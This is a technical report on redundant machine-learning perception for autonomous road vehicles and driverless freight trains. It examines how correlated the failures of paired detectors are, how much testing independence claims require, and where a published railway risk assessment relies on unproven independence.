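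When the two networks had the same training data, changing the initial weights or the architecture made almost no difference to the failure correlation, which stayed at 0.71 for the letters and at 0.73 or 0.74 for the photographs. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs. A statistical test rejected independence in every case.

The networks with separate data also failed more often, although Gottschalk and colleagues gave every network the same amount of data to make the comparison fair. They do not explain the difference. One can use the published averages to estimate how the higher failure rate affected joint failures, assuming that the two networks in a pair are equally reliable.

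| Collection and pair | One network fails | r | Both fail (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything the same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters, everything different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Photographs, everything the same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Photographs, everything different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 26% |

Failures were less correlated in the more diverse pairs, but joint failures were no less common, and with photographs they were more common. Correlation measures how much the failures overlap relative to their number, so it can fall because each network fails on more inputs that the other handles correctly. Reporting only the lower correlation in a safety argument would make this look like an improvement.

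Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight groups of equal size by how uncertain the networks were. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the output probabilities, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain group and close to 1 in the most confident groups, where if one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. Wrong labels in the test collection would produce the same pattern, because both networks would be marked wrong for giving the right answer. The test rejected independence even within the least certain group, so sorting demands by difficulty did not remove the dependence. Littlewood and colleagues had expected this for classes of demands in general.

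Shared confident failures are a problem for designs that use a second network only in doubtful cases. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, the technical notes of the British and Japanese TIGARS project, describes such an ensemble. A first network classifies the input, and a second network, trained on cases that the first found difficult, takes over if the first network's score is indecisive. The project found significant benefits over a single network in classifying computer traffic as harmless or malicious. However, a confident mistake by the first network never reaches the second.

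Training can also discourage shared failures directly. Gottschalk and colleagues penalized one network for giving the same wrong answer as the other. As they increased the penalty's weight, the correlation on the letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy also fell, from more than 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty gave the best result, with a correlation of about 0.5 and a rise of almost one percentage point in the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer, from about 93.5%. Another penalty, applied to the correlation itself, produced negative correlations, which are in theory better than independence, but the ensembles trained with it improved even less.

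Different inputs gave a fairly low correlation even without such a penalty. Five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit from a different angle, as a crude imitation of different sensors. Their average correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all received the same images of letters, though the comparison is only rough because the tasks differ. Each network with a different view failed on 18% to 30% of the digits. All five failed together on about 3%, roughly thirty times the 0.09% expected if their failures were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that this result does not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically and not only in viewing angle.

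### Object detectors on simulated roads

Classifying a digit is simpler than detecting obstacles, because an image of a road can contain many objects and a detector may find some of them and miss others. A detector can also report an object that does not exist. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for this case. For each image, they list all the real objects together with any false objects that a detector has reported. Then

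Cov_OD = 1 − the average share of listed objects that every detector gets wrong,

Cer_OD = 1 − the average share of listed objects that at least one detector gets wrong.

Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is then 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. In the two-by-two table for two detectors, Cer_OD is the share of objects in the cell where both are right, and 1 − Cov_OD is the share in the cell where both are wrong.

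Nagao and Machida took 2,000 images from a camera on a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the true position of every object. They ran seven detectors on the images and computed the measures for all 21 pairs and 35 triples. Three of the detectors, YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, are from the same family. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the approximate share of all errors that both detectors made.

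| Pair | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 7.1% | 32.2% | 22% |
| FCOS and YOLOv11n | 0.928 | 0.721 | 7.2% | 27.9% | 26% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.726 | 9.6% | 27.5% | 35% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 14.5% | 23.2% | 63% |

The two YOLO models agreed most often on correct detections, but they also shared nearly two thirds of their errors. FCOS and SSD shared fewer than a quarter of theirs, but they still did not fail independently. The two percentages in their row add up to the sum of their separate error rates, so those rates average 19.6%. If the detectors failed independently, their joint error rate would be the product of the separate rates, which cannot exceed 3.9% with that average. Their actual joint rate of 7.1% is at least 1.8 times the rate expected under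 independence. For the two YOLO models, the same calculation gives a ratio of at least 4.1.

Nagao and Machida describe Cov_OD as an upper limit on the reliability that any voting rule can achieve. To reach it, a voter would have to select whichever detector was right about each object. The rules they tested fell far short of the limit. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output with mean average precision, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy. FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest Cov_OD, scored 0.551 when the system accepted every detection from either model and 0.445 when it required both to agree. Both scores are lower than the 0.570 that FCOS achieved alone.

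The gap was even wider in a second experiment, in which Nagao and Machida ran a single model, YOLOv8n, on images from one to five cameras mounted side by side. Cov_OD rose from 0.806 with one camera to 0.903 with five. Under the rule that accepts every detection, the precision score fell from 0.522 to 0.387, partly because objects appear in different places in the side cameras' images or are missing from them.

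The measures also treat missed objects and false objects alike. A false object that only one detector reports counts as covered, on the assumption that the voter can discard it. But a vehicle that stops when either channel reports an obstacle would stop for that false object. To find how often both detectors miss a pedestrian, an assessor needs a two-by-two table of real objects only.

Nagao and Machida recommend choosing as the third detector the one with the lowest Cer_OD when paired with each of the existing two. For FCOS and SSD, this rule correctly selects RT-DETR, which raises Cov_OD to 0.947. The rule is less useful for ranking the remaining candidates, since it places YOLOv5n second when its resulting Cov_OD is only the fourth highest. A low Cer_OD can mean that a detector makes different errors from the others, but also that it makes many errors.

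### Whether cheap versions are different enough

In *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, Madahar and Ashmore (2019) argue that machine learning lowers the cost of producing diverse versions. Diversity may also bring greater benefits, because it is hard to specify precisely what an autonomous system should do, and different implementations can then improve performance as well as safety.

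The measurements support the claim about cost. Gottschalk and colleagues could train each of their eight kinds of pair ten times, and Nagao and Machida needed only seven existing detectors to form 56 combinations. However, the cheapest differences, new initial weights and an extra layer, cost almost nothing but did not change the correlation. Separate training data reduced it, but data are expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling a single camera frame at between €0.78 and €22.50, depending on the detail required.

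The results for detectors are more favourable to low-effort diversity. Choosing a model from a different family cut the share of common errors from 63% to as little as 22%. Gottschalk and colleagues found that architecture hardly matters, but their "different" architecture was the same small network with one more layer, so the two results are compatible. The difference between the detectors can't be attributed to architecture alone, because Nagao and Machida did not train them all in the same way. Still, a developer can obtain substantially different detectors without writing one from scratch.

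Combining models improves performance, as expected, but the gain is small and uneven. When Nagao and Machida kept only detections on which at least half of the models agreed, four models together scored 0.609, compared with 0.588 for the best single model. Adding a fifth, weaker model reduced the score to 0.559.

Madahar and Ashmore's argument is about the cost of producing versions. Machine learning does little to reduce the cost of showing that those versions fail differently, because someone still has to collect demands and establish the right answer for each.

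### A camera and a lidar on a golf cart

All the figures so far compare learned components with each other. None of these studies reports a joint failure rate for a learned and a classical detector on the same scenes, which is the figure needed to assess a mixed pair. The results for learned pairs cannot replace it, because their failures may well be more dependent than those of a mixed pair, and these studies do not show by how much.

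TIGARS came closer to pairing a machine-learning component with a classical one, but it did not measure their shared failures. Its test vehicle, a converted Yamaha golf cart, used a YOLO network and a stereo camera to detect people and vehicles and measure their distance. A safety monitor included a lidar that covered the camera's blind spot and could override the vehicle's controls if an obstacle came too close.

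The engineers tested the cart on rollers in a laboratory, using panels with printed pictures as obstacles. In one case, the lidar monitor failed at the job it was installed to do: it either missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance poorly. The engineers moved the obstacle to a place where the lidar could detect it and continued. The failure did not appear in the project's computer simulation, which modelled the equipment as more capable than it was. The small laboratory may have contributed, because the engineers had to scale down the distances. A single event is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that a second type of sensor does not automatically cover the first one's gaps.

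*Mitigating potential deviations*, practical guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov based on the project, advises developers not to assume that failures are independent and to use measured failure correlations where possible. Neither the guidance nor the TIGARS notes give such a measurement for the cart's camera and lidar.

### How many demands a test needs

Suppose that a team runs both components on n demands and observes no joint failure. If the true joint failure rate is q and the demands are independent of each other, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%. For small q, that gives

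q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Zero joint failures in 10,000 demands show only that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If each component fails once in a thousand demands, independence predicts one joint failure in a million, but the test is compatible with a rate three hundred times higher. The test does show that joint failures are at most about a third as frequent as failures of either component, which is useful, but it is far too weak to show independence.

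The demands must also be independent, but successive video frames are not. A pedestrian in view for two seconds appears in about fifty frames, but a detector that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that a vehicle must travel between one and ten metres before a frame provides new evidence.

They use the same bound to estimate how much data a developer would need to show that a perception system is safer than a human driver. In 2019, German road traffic caused about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, they require a tenfold improvement, allow perception to account for half of the remaining risk, and take one frame every ten metres. A direct test then needs 15 billion kilometres without a fatal failure, or 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At the lowest labelling cost, those frames would cost €1.16 trillion, a third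 of Germany's economic output that year.

Redundancy greatly reduces the amount of test data needed only if the channels' failures are almost uncorrelated. If two channels fail independently, each needs a failure rate equal to only the square root of the target, and about 52 million frames are enough to test both. At the same labelling cost per frame, this would cost about €40 million. With a correlation of only 0.01, testing would take 37 billion frames and cost about €29 billion. By the correlation formula, two equally reliable channels fail together at a rate of about p² + rp, where p is the failure rate of each and r is the correlation between their failures. The second term is negligible only if r is much smaller than p, which here is about one failure in 70,000 kilometres. Based on the correlations in their own experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues expect redundancy to reduce the amount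 of test data by a factor of ten at most.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving separately that the correlation r is low enough does not reduce the amount of testing a developer needs. The sampling error of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of demands. Showing that r is no larger than the square root of the target failure rate therefore takes roughly the inverse of the target in demands, about as many as testing the whole system directly.

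### Testing B only on A's failures

Since B's result matters only when A has failed, a team might run B only on A's recorded failures. Suppose A fails on 300 of 300,000 recorded demands, and B succeeds on all 300. By the 3/n rule, B fails on at most about 1% of A's failures. Multiplying this by A's failure rate of one in 1,000 gives a joint failure rate of at most about one in 100,000.

If the team had run B on all 300,000 demands and seen no joint failure, the bound would have been 3/300,000, which is also one in 100,000. The shortcut saves running B on 299,700 demands where its result could not matter, but it adds no statistical evidence. The team still needs 300,000 demands and the right answer for each one to tell when A has failed. It also needs recordings from B's sensors, since images on which a camera algorithm failed can't be used to test a lidar algorithm unless someone recorded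 the lidar data at the same time.

The collected failures must also occur in the same proportions as in operation. Suppose 90% of A's failures in operation happen in fog, and B also fails on one in five of those. The rest happen in low sun, where B never fails. B then fails on 18% of A's failures. If the team collects most of its examples in a sunny region, so that only 10% of them involve fog, the test gives 2%. Simulated failures and images made to be difficult can distort the result in the same way. They are good for finding weaknesses that B shares with A, but the team cannot calculate an operational failure rate from them without knowing how often each kind of failure occurs in operation.

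Retraining A makes the collection out of date. The TIGARS project trained a network to recognise malicious computer traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. On a test set of 170,603 sessions, accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. Yet 784 of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors, nearly half, were on sessions that the original had classified correctly. Testing B on the original network's failures would therefore have covered only about half of the retrained network's failures. The example does not involve perception, and the proportion could differ for a camera network. The TIGARS notes raise the possibility that retraining might remove a camera network's ability to compensate for a particular weakness of the lidar. The project did not study this, but found no reason to rule it out. A developer who updates a learned component should therefore measure joint failures again, as well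 as accuracy.

### Why experiments cannot confirm independence for very rare failures

The most critical systems must fail so rarely that even a well-designed test cannot feasibly measure their failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1991), of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. Aircraft controls may have to meet stricter targets, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure would be more than a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

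A claim that redundancy makes a system ultrareliable can rest almost entirely on the assumption that its components fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and decide by majority vote. Each program fails once in a million executions. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without that assumption, the same failure rates are compatible with any probability of system failure from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

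Confirming by experiment that the programs fail independently requires measuring how often two of them fail together. But if two of the three fail together, the system fails. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair must therefore fail together less often than that, and measuring so low a rate takes as long as testing the whole system. Multiplying the programs' separate failure rates avoids the long test, but it assumes the independence that the test was supposed to show.

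Extrapolating from a shorter test can be badly misleading. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and that a pair fails together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would have a better than 90% chance of producing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the programs fail independently would put their joint failure rate at one in ten billion hours, which is a thousand times too low.

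Butler and Finelli argue that a theory of dependence developed on less reliable programs could not be confirmed for very reliable ones. No law of nature governs programming mistakes, so the theory would have to come from experiments, which could only confirm it for failure rates high enough to observe. They leave open the possibility of a mathematical formulation that needs only measurable quantities, but they know of none. They accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical faults in electronic hardware, because separate housings, power supplies and shielding give a reason to expect it, although testing cannot prove that assumption either.

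Large fleets weaken the argument somewhat for cars. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they accumulate 3.65 million hours in a year. With no joint failure in that time, the 3/n rule gives a bound of less than one per million hours, which is close to Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range. However, the bound holds only if someone would notice every joint failure. If both channels miss a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the car drives on and its records show no problem. Any update to the learned component during the year also interrupts the count.

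Experiments can reveal more about independence at higher failure rates. Butler and Finelli agree that a test can show either that independence fails or that it holds well enough for a low-reliability system. The networks in the studies above fail on 0.4% to 34% of their inputs, so a few thousand images were enough to reject independence and rank the pairs.

Testing can also show how often component B succeeds when component A fails. To show with 95% confidence that B handles at least 90% of the demands on which A fails, a team needs 29 representative failures of A, and B must succeed on all of them. To show that B handles at least 99%, it must succeed on all of 299 such failures. The first result would justify claiming that the pair fails at most a tenth as often as A, whether or not the two components fail independently.

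## A freight train with one learned and one conventional obstacle detector

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) describe their design for an obstacle detection system for freight trains with no driver or other staff on board (grade of automation 4, or GoA 4). They also give a five-step method for calculating how often the system would miss an obstacle, in which they multiply the error probabilities of a learned and a classical detector. They aim for fewer than one undetected obstacle in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. With cameras alone, the calculated rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times lower than the target. However, the calculation assumes that six detectors fail independently of one another.

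### Three modules with two channels each

Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, but a freight train on an ordinary line may meet a car on a level crossing or a person on the rails. Signalling keeps other trains out of its way, but the train has to detect obstacles such as cars and people itself.

The design's basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing without machine learning. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and if the two disagree about the distance, it uses the shorter one. If the channels contradict each other for long, the voter also reports a fault. Gleirscher and colleagues would accept two differently trained networks instead of the mixed pair if they pass the same test of independence.

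Three such modules feed a second voter, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it, but a false alarm from any one channel stops the train. At ten images per second, six channels make 216,000 decisions an hour. To keep false stops below one an hour, each channel would have to raise a false alarm on fewer than about one image in 216,000. The paper gives no false alarm rate.

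Railway standards do not yet set a target for this function, so Gleirscher and colleagues take 10⁻⁷ per hour from earlier risk analyses. This corresponds to safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of four. They justify it by arguing that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. A longer follow-up, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), adds that this argument may not hold for trains carrying dangerous goods, which would need a driver to control or supervise them. Both papers limit the design to 120 km/h because nobody has published reliable error rates for camera-based detection on faster trains.

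### The fault tree and the tests of each channel

The first step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Here the hazard is that a module reports no obstacle when one is present. This can happen if the channels disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly, or if both channels fail at once, either because both cameras deliver bad images or because both programs misread good ones. Gleirscher and colleagues exclude ordinary design errors in the hardware and software by requiring the strictest development process, level 4. That leaves random hardware faults and obstacles that the network or the image-processing program does not recognise.

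In the second step, engineers test each channel for kinds of obstacle that it systematically misses. The method comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards when each packet contains one card at random. With ten equally common cards, the collector needs about 29 packets on average, because the last few cards take a long time to turn up.

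In the detector test, the cards are classes of images. For the network, a class contains images that one can gradually transform into each other without changing the network's answer. For the conventional program, it contains images that follow the same path through the code. The tester draws obstacle images at random from a large database until every known class has appeared, and repeats this many times. The tester then assumes there is one more class, of obstacles that the channel misses, and calculates how many draws would probably reveal it. If that many draws do not reveal such a class, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude with a stated confidence that the list of classes is complete.

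They prefer this method to simply counting misses, which takes very large samples when misses are rare. But the coupon-collector method also takes very large samples when a class is rare. By the 3/n bound, a hidden class that accounts for one obstacle in a million takes about three million draws to find with 95% confidence. Knowing the classes helps a tester check that the images have exercised every known part of the network's behaviour, but it does not make rare obstacles turn up sooner.

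### Comparing the pixels that each channel used

The third step is to show that the two channels fail independently. For the hardware, Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, and no communication link between them. They assume that the system will detect bad weather, which affects both cameras. In their view, the only remaining source of dependence is that the two programs might evaluate images similarly.

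The engineers test whether the two channels' misses are independent by running both channels on the same obstacle images in the same order. For each image, an algorithm by Sun and colleagues identifies the pixels that were essential to a channel's answer. It produces a map the size of the image, with non-zero values for the essential pixels and zeros elsewhere. The engineers then apply a chi-squared test, a standard test of independence, to the two series of maps. If the test indicates dependence, they retrain the network on different data or change its structure. If it does not, they treat the misses as independent and multiply the two error probabilities.

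Gleirscher and colleagues do not explain how to apply the chi-squared test to whole maps. A simple way would be to test one area of the image at a time. In the following invented example with 1,000 images, the numbers in brackets are the counts expected under independence.

| | Conventional channel used the area | Conventional channel did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network used the area | 120 (60) | 80 (140) | 200 |
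| Network did not | 180 (240) | 620 (560) | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

For each of the four cells, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides the result by the expected number. The four results add up to 107. If the channels selected pixels independently, the sum would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this pair would fail the test.

The paper's inference from independent pixel maps to independent misses is doubtful. The following analysis of it is this report's, not the paper's. If two quantities are independent, anything calculated from one is independent of anything calculated from the other. The misses would therefore be independent if the maps were independent in every respect and each map showed whether its channel had missed the obstacle, but neither condition is likely to hold.

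A map shows where a channel found its evidence, but not whether that evidence was good enough. Suppose a grey concrete slab lies on grey ballast at dusk. The network relies on the texture of the slab's surface, and the conventional program relies on the edges of its outline. They use different pixels, but both need contrast, so both miss the slab. Comparing pixel positions may not reveal this shared weakness. If 4% of obstacles have such low contrast, and both channels miss all of these and no others, each channel has an error probability of 0.04, and so does the pair. This joint error probability is 25 times the 0.0016 that independence would give.

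The test can also reject a good pair. If the obstacle is on the left in half of the images and on the right in the other half, two good detectors will both use pixels on the left in the first half and on the right in the second, so their maps will be strongly dependent even if their misses are independent. The engineers would then have to retrain the network because it uses the pixels that show the obstacle. A network that responded to irrelevant parts of the background would be more likely to pass. Peleska and colleagues also require evidence that a network reaches correct answers for the correct reasons, from the part of the image that shows the obstacle. A network that meets this requirement will tend to fail the independence test if the other detector also uses that part of the image.

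Engineers could reduce this problem by comparing pixel positions relative to the obstacle, but low contrast would still make both channels miss it. As with other significance tests, a pair can also pass because the sample was too small to reveal a dependence. Retraining until a pair passes makes it more likely that a dependent pair will be accepted. If the test detects a real dependence 80% of the time, and the engineers try four networks that are all dependent on the conventional channel, the chance that at least one passes is about 59%, assuming the four test results are independent of one another.

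Both channels already process the same obstacle images, so the engineers can run a more direct test without any extra runs. They can count the images that both channels miss, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs. With 10,000 independent images and an error probability of 0.04 for each channel, they should expect 16 joint misses if the channels fail independently, and 400 in the low-contrast example. Even with 24 joint misses, a correlation of only 0.02, a chi-squared test on the misses would reject independence at the 5% level. The pixel maps could then help explain a dependence, for instance by showing that both channels rely on the shadow under an obstacle.

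### Fog that leaves part of the track visible

Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to detect fog because consecutive images will be identical and show no recognisable shapes. They argue that snow and sandstorms will appear as white noise. They expect at least one of a module's two channels to detect these conditions and raise a fault, which leads to an emergency stop, so they consider independence only for the remaining cases.

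This is plausible for fog so dense that the camera sees nothing, but thinner fog is harder to detect. If visibility is 300 metres, the nearest rails and masts are still clear and change from one image to the next, so the images are neither identical nor noise. Yet all six cameras would miss a car standing a kilometre ahead. A train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² from 120 km/h needs about 1.1 kilometres to stop, so it could not stop in time once the car became visible.

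If both channels use the same criterion to check for fog, the second check adds little, because haze that passes one will also pass the other. A better check would estimate how far the camera can see and compare that distance with the train's braking distance. Engineers would still have to test it in many densities of fog, because its failures would affect both channels at once.

### From 0.04 to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

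In the fourth step, Gleirscher and colleagues describe a module as a Markov model, a set of states and the rates at which the system moves between them. In each cycle, the module receives an image that either shows an obstacle or is degraded, for instance because something covers the lens. Each channel takes in the image, interprets it and sends its result to the voter, and a fault can occur at any of these stages. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the module ends the cycle with a wrong result and no warning.

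The model leaves the error probabilities of the two channels as variables, so the model checker produces a formula into which engineers can insert measured values later. In the example, both are set to 0.04, which gives the module an error probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Faults in the cameras, the wiring and the voter are too rare to matter. But the model generates each channel's recognition errors separately, which assumes that they are independent, so the model checker cannot show whether the errors of real channels are independent.

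The 0.04 is also an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues cite published results suggesting that neither kind of channel currently achieves an error probability below 0.02, and Peleska and colleagues report that railway experts found the estimates plausible. The figure applies to a single decision, but a train approaching an obstacle takes many images of it, and errors tend to repeat from one image to the next. The calculation counts each obstacle as one demand, so it does not model how errors combine across images.

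In the fifth step, Gleirscher and colleagues combine three modules. They assume that a train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. If the modules fail independently, the rate of undetected obstacles is

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The 2023 paper incorrectly gives the hazard rate of a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The correct value is 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, as Peleska and colleagues report. The mistake does not affect the final result, which uses only the 0.0016.

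The published range for the module's error probability also differs from the product of the channel errors. For channel errors between 0.02 and 0.1, the product is 0.0004 to 0.01, but Gleirscher and colleagues give 0.0016 to 0.005. Peleska and colleagues lower the bottom of the range to 0.0001, which does not match the product either. The discrepancy does not change the conclusion, because if all six channels failed independently, each could miss one obstacle in ten and the system would still meet the target. The module error would then be 0.01, and the three modules together would miss obstacles at a rate of about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just inside the target.

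Gleirscher and colleagues also cite a rule in the railway standard EN 50129 that exempts systems with such low module failure rates from detecting triple faults. But they acknowledge that the standard accepts redundancy as a way to make a system fail-safe only against random hardware faults, which do not include a class of obstacles that a network has not learned to recognise. They therefore propose certifying the detectors under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for errors caused by imperfect machine learning and sets no numerical targets of this kind.

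### How much dependence the target allows

One can also calculate from the target how much dependence the design can tolerate. At two obstacles a day, a target of 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour means that all three modules may miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times per million obstacles. Each module misses 1,600 per million. So when one module misses an obstacle, the other two may both miss it in at most 1.2/1,600, or 0.075%, of cases. The next table shows the results for other values.

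| Share of one module's misses that the other two share | Undetected obstacles per hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00026% (independence) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 |
| 100% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 |

The modules are allowed to fail together almost 300 times as often as independence predicts, but the allowance is still small in absolute terms. The common-cause figures that Littlewood cites for redundant hardware are about a hundred to five hundred times higher, so a claim of 0.075% needs strong evidence.

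Dependence between the two channels of one module matters much less than dependence between modules. If the three modules failed independently, each could miss up to 1.06% of obstacles, because 0.0106³ is about 1.2 in a million. The second channel could then miss about a quarter of the obstacles that the first one misses. The pixel test therefore checks for dependence between channels, where the design can tolerate the most. For independence between modules, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on different training and different image-recognition software.

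That is a weak basis, because the six channels are of only two kinds. If every module is a mixed pair, the train has three neural networks and three conventional programs, all of which process camera images. Gottschalk and colleagues found failure correlations of about 0.6 between networks with separate training data. If that figure applied here, a second network would miss roughly 60% of the obstacles that the first one missed. Suppose that a third network also misses 60% of those that the first two miss, and that the same holds for the conventional programs. The three networks would then all miss 1.44% of obstacles (0.04 × 0.6 × 0.6), and so would the three programs. Even if the networks failed independently of the programs, the train would miss about 207 obstacles per million, over 170 times the allowance. Correlations measured on small test images cannot predict how a real train would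 perform, but the example shows that a mixed pair whose two members fail independently is not enough if engineers install three similar copies of it.

Conditions that make every camera miss an obstacle must be just as rare. If 1% of obstacles occur in thin fog, and all six channels miss them whenever the fog check fails, the check may fail on no more than about one in 8,300 of these obstacles. A kind of obstacle that no camera can distinguish from the ballast would use up the allowance if it made up 1.2 in every million obstacles. Engineers could test each channel on thousands of images without encountering such an obstacle.

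To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the three modules together miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million, engineers would need about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss, according to the 3/n bound. Testing two modules only on obstacles the third had missed would take about 4,000 of those misses, but collecting them would still take 2.5 million obstacles.

A single train that encounters two obstacles a day would need about 3,400 years to encounter 2.5 million. A thousand trains could do it in three and a half years, if every miss were discovered and the networks stayed unchanged. Testing on a database of images would be faster, but the database would have to contain that many different obstacles in realistic proportions, as seen by all six cameras. Revealing a substantial dependence within one module would take only 10,000 images.

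### Other targets and other sensors

Later railway researchers disagree on how safe an obstacle detector has to be. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that earlier risk analyses reached partly different targets. The German safe.trAIn project, which studied a driverless regional train, considers it appropriate for the system to fail on at most 1% of demands, whereas the freight-train calculation allows 1.2 failures in a million.

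A 1% objective can be met without assuming that the channels fail independently. If each channel missed 4% of obstacles, the pair would meet the objective even if the second channel missed a quarter of the obstacles that the first one missed. A test on about 300 representative obstacles without a joint miss would demonstrate at 95% confidence that the pair meets the objective. However, if a train did encounter two obstacles a day, a 1% failure probability would mean an average of one undetected obstacle every 50 days. Whether the objective is acceptable therefore depends on how often obstacles occur, and Thomas and Conrad list the use of obstacle frequency data among the questions still under discussion.

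Human drivers are one possible standard of comparison. Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 analysis of railway accidents that found drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they rarely see an obstacle in time. Simply assuming one human error per thousand hours would set a much stricter requirement than this result suggests.

Thomas and Conrad still regard redundancy as necessary, since a single learned component seldom reaches the required safety level. They list several options: a conventional component can check a learned one or work beside it, several dissimilar learned components can vote, and the system can compare the components' results with information from maps, satellite positioning and wheel sensors. They describe "non-conventional redundancies" as one of the five pillars of safe.trAIn's safety argument. The other four are suitable development processes,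 an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, testing with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation.

The project's published accounts cover learned components more fully than pairs of components. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) sets out the project's method for building a safety argument and applies it to a single network that finds the track in camera images. The method starts from a list of known problems with machine learning and requires evidence that each is under control. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, go through the project's list of 22 such concerns. The list includes wrong labels, poor robustness and changes in the operating data, but not the possibility that two redundant components fail on the same obstacle, so an engineer could address every item without learning anything about joint failures.

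Some of the problems that the project could not resolve also limit any attempt to measure joint failures. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, safe.trAIn could not show that the gap between synthetic and real data was small enough, or that the network was reliable in rare and unusual situations. A presentation by safe.trAIn (2025) says that the project explored designs with redundancy and planned to evaluate all its approaches quantitatively in a virtual test field. *safe train*, a summary by the German standards institute DIN, confirms that the project developed its driverless system as a concept and validated it in such a test field. Engineers can simulate as many obstacles as they want, each with a correct label. But if the simulation makes haze too thin or dark clothing too easy to see, both channels will detect obstacles that they would miss on a real line, and the measured joint failure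 rate will be too low.

Two papers on recognising railway signs and signals use a conventional component to check a network's output. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), a monitor on a shunting train checks the signs that the network has recognised. The monitor can catch a wrong answer, but not a sign that the network has overlooked. The researchers rely on systematic testing and other measures for overlooked signs. The freight train's conventional channel searches the image itself, so it can find an obstacle that the network has missed.

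A check can also reject correct answers. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train* (2024) reports simulations of a train that reads signals with a neural network. Without checks, the train was safe in 100% of runs, but only because the network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist, which kept the train from reaching a real one. Other simulations added a check on the network's detections, or a rule that stops the train if the network detects no signal where the map shows one, or both. The train was then safe in 63% to 100% of runs, depending on the combination. Some simulations exempted stop signals from the check on detections because it could wrongly reject a real one. Missed signals remained a problem where the map-based rule did not apply.

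The German project AutomatedTrain relies less on cameras by combining different kinds of sensor. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain environment sensor system* lists lidar, long-range radar, ultrasonic sensors, and colour and infrared cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues also recommend adding radar and lidar to lower the risk further. Radar does not need visible contrast between a slab and the ballast, so it could detect some of the obstacles that all six cameras would miss.

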